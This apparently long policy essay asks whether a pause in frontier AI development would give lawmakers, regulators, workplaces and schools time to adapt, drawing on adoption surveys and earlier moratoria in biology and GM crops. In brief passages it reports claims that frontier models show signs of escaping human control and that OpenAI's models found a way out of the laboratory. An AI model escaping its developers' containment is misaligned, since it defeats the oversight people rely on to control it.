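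An election might make lawmakers more likely to act. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as power shifts. Parekh writes that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, but the president would still have to sign it. A one-year pause that began in January 2027 would end before the next general election for Congress, and a new president would not take office until January 2029. Supporters who hope that time will bring political agreement therefore need either a long pause or a president who changes position.

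Supporters of new rules were not ready for a pause in 2026 either. Lifland and colleagues published their proposals for pacing American AI in August after spending "the better part of a week" on them. They called the proposals tentative and hoped to have firmer ones in a few months. If a pause had begun that day, supporters would have spent its first months deciding what to ask Congress for.

### Britain and China

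Britain has less of a staffing problem than most countries because its AI Security Institute already employs people who can test frontier models. But no law requires companies to submit to the institute's tests, so it depends on their cooperation.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants an international agreement on AI. On 30 November he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of it. His office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and will use the year to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A parliamentary committee asked for a dedicated British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that it should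 wait for the compact's principles, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026).

A shared standard would make a later British law easier to defend, but agreeing on the standard first is risky because British legislators could end up waiting for twenty governments before they begin a process that took the EU more than three years. If Kokotajlo is right that companies may fully automate their research in 2027, the compact will probably come too late unless development slows first. A pause would help Britain considerably, though much less if the other governments took it as permission to postpone the talks.

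China has shown that a government can make AI rules quickly. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and brought the final version into force that August, less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared. Officials moved quickly partly because they did not have to win over an opposition, the courts or 27 member states. They have taken much longer over a general AI law, which the cabinet first put on its legislative plan in 2023.

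On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. That month an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human control. Washington and Beijing also have a starting point for talks, because the White House took steps in September towards a hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents to each other (Amodei applauds this in a note to his November essay). All of these governments started work without waiting for a pause, but only China has a record of finishing within months.

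### Whether a pause would take the pressure off

Much of this activity followed a shock. ChatGPT led European lawmakers to rewrite their draft, and the Grok scandal led them to ban nudification apps. Amodei says Claude Mythos Preview's skill at hacking proved that AI models are now strategically important, both nationally and globally, and he noticed policymakers becoming more willing to act. If governments regulate only after something alarming happens, they might pass fewer rules in a calm year.

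Some shocks would continue during a pause, because they don't all come from new frontier models. People could still use existing models to make fake nude pictures, commit fraud and break into computers, and victims would keep complaining to their representatives. Pressure would probably fall most for the rules that supporters of a pause most want, those against loss of control, because the most alarming evidence about that risk comes from the newest models.

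In the earlier example, a 12-month pause meant that the inspectors arrived six months early instead of six months late. If the pause made Congress complacent and it started work six months later, the inspectors would arrive exactly on time. The public would be worse off than with no pause only if Congress delayed by more than a year. Some legislatures do delay that long, so this could happen, but critics would need to show that a pause would cause such a delay.

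Europe's experience suggests that the pressure of rapid AI progress can't be relied on to make regulators work faster. AI advanced very fast in 2025 and 2026, and the European standards writers still missed their deadline. Alarm can lead politicians to pass a short ban or add a missing subject to a draft, but it isn't enough to get technical standards written or inspectors trained. It may even lead to worse rules, as the unexplained American order in June suggests.

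Europe's experience also shows that a deadline is weak if the people who set it can move it. A pause with a fixed end date would put some pressure on legislators, but they could let the date pass without acting. A pause that ended only when a regulator was ready would shift the pressure to companies. They would be losing money every month, so they would have a strong reason to help get the law passed and the inspectors hired, much as biologists in the 1970s wanted safety rules so that they could resume their experiments. But companies might also press for a weak agency, and people who never wanted development to resume might try to keep the agency from opening.

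### Rules that can change without a new law

Collingridge thought governments would often be wrong about a technology, so they should favour decisions they could easily correct later rather than wait until they understood it. Many lawyers answer the pacing problem in the same way. They propose that a legislature set a rule's purpose and choose a body to apply it, then let that body change the details.

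Parts of the AI Act already work like this. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and gives the developer extra duties. The Commission can change that number, or add to the list of high-risk uses, without repeating the full legislative process. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties. They finished in July 2025, about ten months after starting and two months late, which is far better than the standards bodies did.

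A rule can also be based on what a model can do. In September, Amodei was open to limiting the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research, but he now prefers capability thresholds applied by a qualified agency. The agency could update its tests as models changed, without another vote in Congress.

Amodei suggests something similar for medicines, where he worries more about rules that hold AI back. American or European approval of a new drug typically takes 7 to 8 years, and he expects AI to send regulators many more candidates. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept an AI simulation instead of an animal test. They could then allow such simulations as soon as they worked, rather than starting a long debate then.

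Courts can adapt too, because a judge can decide whether a company took reasonable care without waiting for a law that covers the latest model. Amodei therefore doesn't want compliance with AI rules to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability alone isn't enough. It works least well for the worst dangers, since nobody can sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

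Flexible rules weaken the case that lawmakers need a pause every time AI improves. They still require agreement, because a legislature has to trust an agency before giving it so much discretion, and the June order gives companies and citizens some reason for caution. They also make much of lawmaking an ongoing task. An agency that can revise its thresholds at any time needs staff who know when to do so, and with a new frontier model every few months, those staff would have little time between decisions.

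## Whether workplaces and schools would catch up

A regulator can revise a threshold by changing a document, but an office or school has to change what hundreds of people do each day. Few have made much progress with the AI they already have. In *The Overhang*, Ethan Mollick (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can do weeks of human work when guided well, yet the capabilities of existing models "are barely being used". Mollick, a management professor, learned that Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, only when it did so while making a trailer for his book.

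This capability overhang would give workplaces and schools plenty to work on during a pause. Whether they would use the time depends on why they haven't caught up already.

### Why slower progress would suit the companies

The business analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thinks slower progress would help the leading AI companies commercially, though he believes Amodei's call for pacing comes from a real concern about safety. He says models have improved so fast that the companies now face several "overhangs", including unused capability, and that "slowing model improvement would reduce the overhangs".

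A harness is the software that connects a model to files, tools and other programs. He argues that Claude Opus 4.5 became compelling in late 2025 because of changes to its coding harness rather than the model itself. Customers would have to adapt to changes like these even during a pause.

The companies also have a financial reason to concentrate on products. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) expect slower data center construction to let developers refocus on useful applications. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

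Thompson doesn't support pacing, and a week earlier he had called Amodei's proposal unrealistic and mostly geared to political control of AI. But his commercial argument gives some reason to expect that companies would use a pause to help customers adopt AI, because they would profit from it. They would have much less reason to help a school decide where pupils should not use it.

### How far AI has spread

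Surveys of AI use give very different results because they ask different people. The Census Bureau asks American businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives the latest result. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a random sample of American employees, while *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), from the consulting firm McKinsey, uses the firm's own online survey. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms for the Banque de France, the country's central bank.

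| Survey | Who answered | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses of all sizes | Reported December 2026 | 25% used AI in the past two weeks |
| Gallup | US employees | August 2026 | 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week, 16% daily |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | 37% report any gain in operating profit from AI |
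| Genre and Parpais | About 7,000 firms with 20 or more employees | February–April 2026 | 67% use generative AI, and 31% of those have seen productivity gains |

The Census figure is low partly because it counts every firm equally, regardless of size. In May, 37 percent of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20 percent of those with four or fewer. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) similarly found that about 18 percent of firms but 41 percent of individuals used AI for work in late 2025. The French figure is high partly because it leaves out the smallest firms and includes firms that are only experimenting.

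McKinsey's respondents are also unusually likely to work for large organisations. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36 percent of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Since only 37 percent of this group report any effect on profit, small firms have probably gained even less.

People are getting more out of AI than their organisations are. For example, an employee can write a report in half the time but still wait a week for someone to approve it. ITPro quotes a McKinsey partner as saying that 80 percent of respondents had become more productive. In Gallup's May survey, 65 percent of employees at organisations with AI said it had improved their productivity, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works.

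Adoption is speeding up, though. Firms' plans at the beginning of 2025 proved about right by that June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), but the latest Census figure is 2.3 percentage points above what firms had predicted six months earlier. The share of businesses using AI rose from 19.8 percent in early May to 25 percent in the latest results. At that rate, it would reach about a third by the end of a year-long pause and half by about the middle of 2029.

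### Electric motors on old shafts

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes the slow spread of an earlier technology, electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the early 1920s, about four decades after the stations opened.

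Before electricity, a steam engine drove a factory's machines through long shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the work much as it was. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

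Owners often needed a new building to get all of these benefits, and few would scrap a factory that still made money. Productivity growth in American manufacturing finally jumped in the 1920s. David statistically linked about half of the acceleration to the growing use of electric motors.

An office that uses a chatbot to write the same weekly report faster is like the factory with a single large motor. To go further, an insurer, for example, would have to give an AI agent access to its claims records, decide which claims the agent may settle, and retrain the staff who used to settle them. A better model removes few of the obstacles that hold companies back once models improve. *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* (Miller, 2026) lists these as data, identity (controlling which people and programs may use which systems), workflows and testing.

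Training depends a good deal on managers. Gallup found that only 26 percent of employees say their organisation has communicated a clear plan for AI. Employees who strongly agree that their manager supports using AI are 8.7 times as likely to strongly agree that it has transformed their organisation's work. This doesn't prove that support causes the change, since managers may be more supportive where AI already works well. But a company can write a plan without a pause in AI development.

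Someone also has to decide who pays when AI makes a mistake. In November 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but in February 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and ordered it to compensate him. It took 15 months to resolve a small claim about a simple chatbot. Harder questions, such as how to divide the blame between an insurer, its software supplier and the employee who approved an AI agent's decision, may take years of disputes and contracts.

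AI will probably spread faster than factory electrification did, because a firm can subscribe to a model within a day and doesn't need a new building to use it. But even if AI spread ten times as fast as electrification, the process would take about four years, and a one-year pause would cover only a quarter of that.

A pause might also speed up adoption by making investment safer. Imagine that an insurer spends $1.2 million redesigning its claims department around current models and then saves $100,000 a month. If a new model makes the design obsolete after nine months of savings, the insurer loses $300,000. But if the redesign takes six months and a pause keeps new models from arriving for two years, the insurer gets 18 months of savings and comes out $600,000 ahead. In practice, much of the redesign, such as tidy records and clear rules about who approves what, would stay useful with a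 new model.

Other firms may be waiting for a better model. In the French survey, 38 percent of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using AI more. Some of them could find uses if they looked harder, as Mollick did with Blender, but others may have work that current models can't do. A pause would encourage firms that are tired of constant change and hold back firms that need better models, and nobody has measured which group is larger.

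### Fewer jobs for beginners

The most worrying evidence on jobs concerns young people. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026 to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with those in which it can do few. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

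The 19 percent figure compares young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI with their employment in the least exposed. Since November 2022, employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the first group and grown by about 10 percent in the second, so the ratio between them has fallen by 19 percent (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the least exposed occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that AI has destroyed a fifth of young people's jobs in the most exposed ones.

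Employers seem to have adjusted their staffing mainly by hiring fewer beginners, not by dismissing people. The declines are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks, and they remain when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work. These findings are consistent with an effect of AI, but the researchers call them descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and the gaps are larger in their sample than in national surveys.

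French evidence points partly the same way. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. These results are compatible because an employer can hire fewer permanent staff while fewer people leave or more work on temporary contracts. Hiring normally changes before headcount does, so France may be at an early stage of what happened in America, or the effect may be smaller and fade.

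Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market, or something else affecting both kinds of job, caused much of the decline. AI could still have reduced hiring somewhat further in the exposed jobs.

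All three studies compare groups of jobs that differ in more than their exposure to AI. Exposure also usually measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer has bought it. A study that followed similar employers before and after they adopted AI would be more convincing, though firms that adopt early may differ from the rest in other ways. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) describes the net effect on jobs as still uncertain. A longer version attributes this uncertainty to the short time span of the evidence and firms' modest use of AI.

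A pause would help reduce that uncertainty. Models are now improving while more firms adopt them, so researchers can't easily separate the effects of better models from those of wider use. If models stopped improving but adoption continued, economists could see whether the gap for young workers kept widening.

Managers' forecasts are a poor guide to how quickly AI will reduce headcount. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 percent of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14 percent reported a reduction when the year was over. Now 39 percent expect a reduction. American firms have lately adopted AI faster than they planned, so these managers may be overestimating how quickly AI replaces people after firms adopt it.

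### What schools have changed

Students took up AI much faster than schools prepared for it. In *AI Use in Schools Is Quickly Increasing but Guidance Lags Behind* (2025), the American research institute RAND found that about 54 percent of students used AI for school. Only 45 percent of school principals said their school or district had a policy or guidance on it. More than 80 percent of students said their teachers had not explicitly taught them how to use AI for schoolwork.

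Teacher training on AI has grown quickly. RAND's *More Districts Are Training Teachers on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 23 percent of US school districts had trained teachers on AI by autumn 2023 and 48 percent by autumn 2024. Some of these districts may have offered only one session, so the share of teachers who can redesign a course around AI is surely smaller. By then, 67 percent of low-poverty districts had provided training, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty districts. A pause would give poorer districts more time to train teachers, but it would not fund the training.

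Authorities can change exams quickly when they want to. In December 2025 ACCA, a professional body for accountants, announced that it would stop most remote exams from March 2026 because it could no longer keep up with AI-assisted cheating. Candidates would instead sit them under supervision at a test centre. Such a change is nearly a one-off, because keeping phones and computers out of the room blocks future chatbots as well as current ones.

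Deciding what to examine is harder. England's government began a review of its school curriculum in July 2024, and the final report was published in November 2025. The government plans to publish the new curriculum by spring 2027 and have schools begin teaching it in September 2028, more than four years after the review began. A six-month pause in AI development starting in January 2027 would end more than a year before any pupil used the new curriculum, and a two-year pause would end just after the first term of teaching.

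Beijing's education authorities moved faster, telling schools in March 2025 to provide at least eight hours of AI teaching a year from that September. But adding eight hours is much easier than deciding which parts of mathematics or essay writing pupils still need to practise by hand. Schools will have to revisit that decision as models improve.

Even a perfectly timed curriculum would become outdated, because a child who starts secondary school in 2028 will look for work in the 2030s, long after a two-year pause has ended. Schools can partly protect pupils by teaching subjects in enough depth that pupils can notice when AI is wrong. Mollick similarly argues that experts get more out of AI because they can judge its work.

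### If the frontier stood still

If developers paused frontier AI development in January 2027, firms would keep adopting existing models and learning from them. During a pause in releases in June 2026, NLW's *The Capability Overhang Playbook* told podcast listeners to use the time to catch up. NLW's suggestions included testing models on one's own work, gathering the background material the models need and building agents, none of which requires a stronger model.

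Existing models would also continue to disrupt employment during a pause. If the shortfall in young people's employment kept growing by about four points a year, it would widen during a one-year pause even without better models. Voters might conclude that the pause had failed, even though a pause on development would not protect them from models already on sale.

Older workers could also lose their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that among displaced workers, those aged 35 and over are suffering most. This needn't contradict the Stanford results, because beginners suffer mainly when firms stop hiring, while older employees are more likely to suffer after a layoff.

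The layoffs may come in a recession. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs, who found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. A badly managed pause could cause such a downturn. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022, and that work was one of the few strong areas when total US employment fell in November. If a long pause stopped this construction, firms might use the resulting downturn to replace staff with the models they already had.

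Some adjustment mainly takes time. Staff get better with practice, firms replace old software when it wears out, and students who see fewer openings in one occupation can train for another. A student who began a four-year degree in 2023 chose it when AI could do far less than it can now. If AI advanced more slowly, the next students could choose with a better idea of what jobs will be available when they graduate.

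Other adjustments require a deliberate decision. American unemployment insurance supports people who have lost a job after earning enough to qualify, so it usually gives nothing to graduates who haven't found their first job. If AI harms young people mainly by keeping them out of first jobs, a ten-year pause won't make them eligible. Legislators would have to change the rules or pay for something else, such as subsidised first jobs. The French Treasury wants public authorities to support workers who have to change occupation, which also requires funding.

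Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice and mentorship. Beginners acquire that knowledge at work, but a firm that pays to train them can lose them to a competitor once they are useful. Each firm may therefore prefer to let others do the training, and no employer can easily solve this problem alone. During a pause, the problem could get worse every year as experienced people retire and too few beginners learn to replace them.

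## What earlier moratoria did with their time

No AI developer has stopped work for long enough to show what laboratories and governments would do with a year-long pause, but biologists and governments have paused other technologies for longer. In 1974, biologists put off some experiments that combined DNA from different species. In 2014, the US government stopped funding research that might make certain viruses more dangerous. From late 1998 until 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops.

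| | Recombinant DNA | Virus research | GM crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stopped | Biologists worldwide, voluntarily | The US government, as a funder | EU governments, by withholding approval |
| What stopped | Two types of experiment | New money for work likely to make three kinds of virus deadlier or more contagious | Approval of new products |
| How long | July 1974 to February 1975 | October 2014 to December 2017 | October 1998 to May 2004 |
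| What came of it | Containment rules, then US guidelines in 1976 | A risk study and a review procedure | Laws on approval, labelling and tracing |
| How it ended | A conference agreed to resume most work | The health department adopted the procedure | The European Commission approved a sweet corn without the governments' agreement |

### Seven months in 1974 and 1975

By 1973 biologists could join DNA from two species and copy the result, known as recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, so a strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might conceivably escape the lab and spread. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed one such experiment after a colleague objected in 1971.

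In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They also called for an international meeting early the next year. The pause would last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

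Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They still understood the hazards poorly, and Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the laboratory. The conference sorted experiments into four levels of risk, with stricter containment at each level, and recommended using bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Researchers were already developing such strains during the pause. Most work could now resume, but the most dangerous experiments had to wait.

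The biologists met the second of their two conditions, but only on paper, because the weakened bacteria weren't ready. The NIH did not issue its guidelines until July 1976, and until then the biologists worked under the conference's provisional rules. Waiting for the guidelines would have extended the pause from seven months to two years.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that scientists can control risky research and still make progress, because decades of work followed without a documented public health incident. That record doesn't show that the pause prevented any harm. Within a few years, experience suggested that the danger had been small all along, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in late 1978. A better defence is that the precaution did little to slow research. By September 1978, only four years after the letter, scientists at the new company Genentech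 and their partners had made human insulin in bacteria.

The biologists did much less during their pause for people outside their field. David Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but they left him out. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) quotes the verdict that "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident at Asilomar". Berg later recalled that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). The narrow agenda is probably also why the conference could finish in less than four days, since the ethics of human genetic engineering might have taken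 far longer to settle.

### Nine months that became thirty-eight

Virologists began with a short voluntary pause. In late 2011, news emerged that two teams had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which often stand in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause lasted a year. A month after it ended, the NIH published a procedure for reviewing such research.

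Two years later, government laboratories reported a series of accidents, including shipments of live anthrax and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials. That October the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. Agencies could make exceptions for urgent work. An advisory board would draft recommendations, the National Academies would hold a conference on them, and the pause would end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials allowed six months for the advice and three for the policy.

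The advisory board took 19 months to give its advice, and officials took another 19 months to produce the policy. In that time the board commissioned a 1,000-page study of risks and benefits, the National Academies held two meetings, and officials wrote eight criteria that a project must satisfy. The advisers took three times as long as planned and the officials took six times as long, although the advisers had the harder scientific work. Only the health department ever adopted a review procedure, so the pause formally continued for any other agency that might have wanted to fund such research.

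Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University told CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that he would have liked to see whether the procedure worked before the pause ended. He had a point, since the department reviewed only four projects over the next seven years, yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did work that might create viruses of this kind. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

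The policy didn't last either. Disputes over the origin of COVID-19 reopened the debate, and in July 2026 the government ended federal funding for "dangerous" research of this type, as CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, are still on hold, according to Huxiu's *Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, says the new policy is so uncertain in practice that it could prove too loose or too strict. After 12 years, three of them during a pause, officials and scientists still disagree about which experiments to forbid.

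### Five and a half years without an approval

EU governments stopped approving GM products after October 1998, though no document established the halt. In June 1999 five of them, including France and Italy, declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain. Lieberman and Gray (2006) call the episode "a study in ambiguity" in *The so-called ‘moratorium’ on the licensing of new genetically modified (GM) products*. According to InforMEA, a World Trade Organization panel later had to decide whether there had been a moratorium, and found that there had.

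The EU used the time to write laws. A directive in 2001 required fuller risk assessments, monitoring after sale, and approvals that expire after ten years. The EU set up a food safety agency in 2002 and in 2003 passed the labelling and tracing rules that the five governments had asked for. These measures are still the core of European GM law.

But the governments that wanted the halt could also vote on the law that was supposed to end it, so a minister who disliked GM crops had little reason to hurry. GMWatch's *EU member states refuse to reconsider the moratorium* (2002) reported that in October 2002 environment ministers failed to agree on labelling and tracing, and then refused to reconsider the halt.

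The new laws did not produce agreement either. On 19 May 2004 the European Commission approved a pest-resistant sweet corn on its own authority, after the member states had failed to reach a decision (Scott, in *Euro GM moratorium ends*). By January 2006 it had approved five products this way, and no majority of governments had backed any of them, according to Reuters' *EU ponders GM plan* (2006). In 2015 the EU gave up on a common answer and let each country ban the growing of GM crops on its own territory, which more than half did. Many voters objected to GM food for reasons that a label could not address, such as distrust of the companies or a wish to protect traditional farming.

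Research shrank as well. Field trials of GM crops in the EU fell by 87 percent between 1998 and 2003 (Mitchell, 2003, *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research*). The halt applied to sales rather than trials, but companies saw little point in testing crops they couldn't sell. Each year there was less new evidence about how these crops behave in European fields for the Europeans who wanted it.

### Time well used and time that passed

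The 1974 pause was the shortest and the most productive, and its narrowness helped. A biologist could usually tell whether a planned experiment was one of the two types. Under the 2014 pause, it was harder to say which virus projects were "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous strain. The NIH decided that the pause did not cover a coronavirus project it funded in Wuhan, and in 2021 a senator and the head of the NIH's infectious disease institute argued angrily over whether such work counted. The European halt covered every new GM crop, whatever its risks, so a crop couldn't be exempted even if there was good evidence that it was safe.

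It also matters whether people can do the necessary work without the activity they have stopped. Biologists could weaken bacteria and design safer laboratories while the riskiest experiments were on hold. Virologists had a harder time, because they could answer some of their questions only by making the dangerous virus. They could still do some work. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the ferret studies, told CIDRAP that his team had used a system without live virus to identify mutations that might help bird flu adapt to mammals.

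It is hard to draw a recipe for other pauses from the virus pause. It had a fairly narrow scope, a named board with a task, and a written condition for ending, and much of the work was analysis that needed no new viruses. Even so, it lasted four times as long as planned and led to a procedure that reviewed about one project every two years.

One likely reason the 2014 pause lasted so long is that the officials who could end it lost little by waiting. Virologists lost their funding while officials in other offices revised drafts. In contrast, the biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 later met at Asilomar and wrote the rules for restarting them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the flu researchers who stopped their own work in 2012 still took six times as long as they had planned, but they were waiting for governments to write the rules. A pause that depends on a government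 policy should probably be planned to last much longer than its organisers would like, or have provisional rules that let safer work resume first.

The biologists also had a deadline, because their letter called for a meeting early in 1975 at which they had to reach a decision. The drawback was that they judged the safety of their own work, as OpenAI did when it ended its pauses in 2026.

### How far AI resembles biology

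People who write about AI often cite the Asilomar conference. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compares the "short-lived moratorium" of the 1970s with proposals for AI. It says the conference proposed the moratorium, but the conference mostly ended it. The comparison holds best for the work researchers can do during a pause. Alignment researchers and security engineers can do much of their work without training new models, so they are better placed to use a pause than virologists were.

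The biologists restarted when they could contain the organisms, without waiting to understand them fully, and that condition is also useful for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift a worldwide halt only when people have "justified confidence" that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe, and expects this to take "years or decades". It would allow more kinds of AI work as understanding improves, which resembles the graded rules of 1975. Christiano's proposal to resume once laboratories are secure is closer to what the biologists did. It is also riskier than waiting for justified confidence, because AI models, unlike bacteria, can look for a way out of the laboratory, and OpenAI's models have found one.

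Commercial pressure is far greater now. In 1975 recombinant DNA had "no practical application", as Berg and colleagues put it. Even so, Stanford had filed for a patent on the technique in November 1974, four months into the pause, on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter calling for it. One of them, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech in 1976. By early 1977 several laboratories were competing to copy the insulin gene, and one in San Francisco used bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. Its scientists kept working with the results for weeks after they discovered the breach. Yi reports that an observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". If two years of commercial interest could lead biologists who had recently agreed to a pause to break NIH rules, a voluntary AI pause lasting more than a few months looks fragile.

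Genentech won the insulin race partly by getting around the rules. The guidelines were strictest for natural animal DNA, which might carry unknown viruses, so Boyer had chemists build the insulin gene from scratch. This was a good outcome, because a synthetic gene contains no hidden virus. But an AI company that got around a limit on pretraining would still have a more capable model, so a narrow pause may leave much of the danger in place.

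Regulators face a similar problem if they define what a pause covers by what a model can do. American officials moved from a list of viruses to a definition based on how contagious and deadly the virus produced by an experiment was likely to be. Some researchers objected that nobody can know this before doing the experiment. Epstein reasonably answers that people shouldn't have to finish an experiment to find out whether they should have started it. Amodei's capability thresholds raise the same difficulty, since nobody can test a model before training it. The four reviews in seven years suggest that such a threshold can miss a lot if developers decide for themselves whether they are near it.

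A handful of companies build frontier models, so fewer people would have to agree to a pause than in 1974. But the NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research and could withdraw its money from anyone who broke the rules. No single funder has that power over the AI companies. None of the virus policies covered privately funded research, and extending them would have required new regulations or a new law. A government that wanted to hold AI companies to a pause would probably also need legislation, which would take time to pass.

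Slow deliberation is also a bigger problem in AI. Suppose governments had begun a process like the virus review in October 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. If it also took 38 months, it would finish this month. If the pause had fully held, the rules would still fit the models. If it had stopped only the largest training runs, officials would be finishing rules for GPT-4 while developers used something much stronger. Virologists, by contrast, could resume in 2017 much where they had left off. During Europe's GM halt, development continued elsewhere. Farmers outside Europe roughly tripled the area they planted with GM crops between 1998 and 2004, while European governments were still arguing about whether to allow them.

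Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, which is the biggest difference from the two laboratory pauses. The experiments deferred in 1974 had no customers, so stopping them largely kept the risk from growing. The GM halt is a closer match, because it left 18 products already authorised in the EU while people in other countries ate GM food every day. That halt on new products also affected old ones. The US trade office complained, in a statement in Times Higher Education's *Biotech Crops* (2006), that it shut out most American corn, because exporters mix new varieties with approved ones. AI companies also update their products constantly, so regulators would have to decide when an improved version of an existing model counts as a new one.

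Daily use of existing models would give researchers and regulators far more evidence during an AI pause than the biologists had at Asilomar. That evidence should help them find out how models fail and which safeguards work. It may help less in settling what people want from AI. European governments, for example, could not agree on GM food even with years of other countries' experience to draw on.
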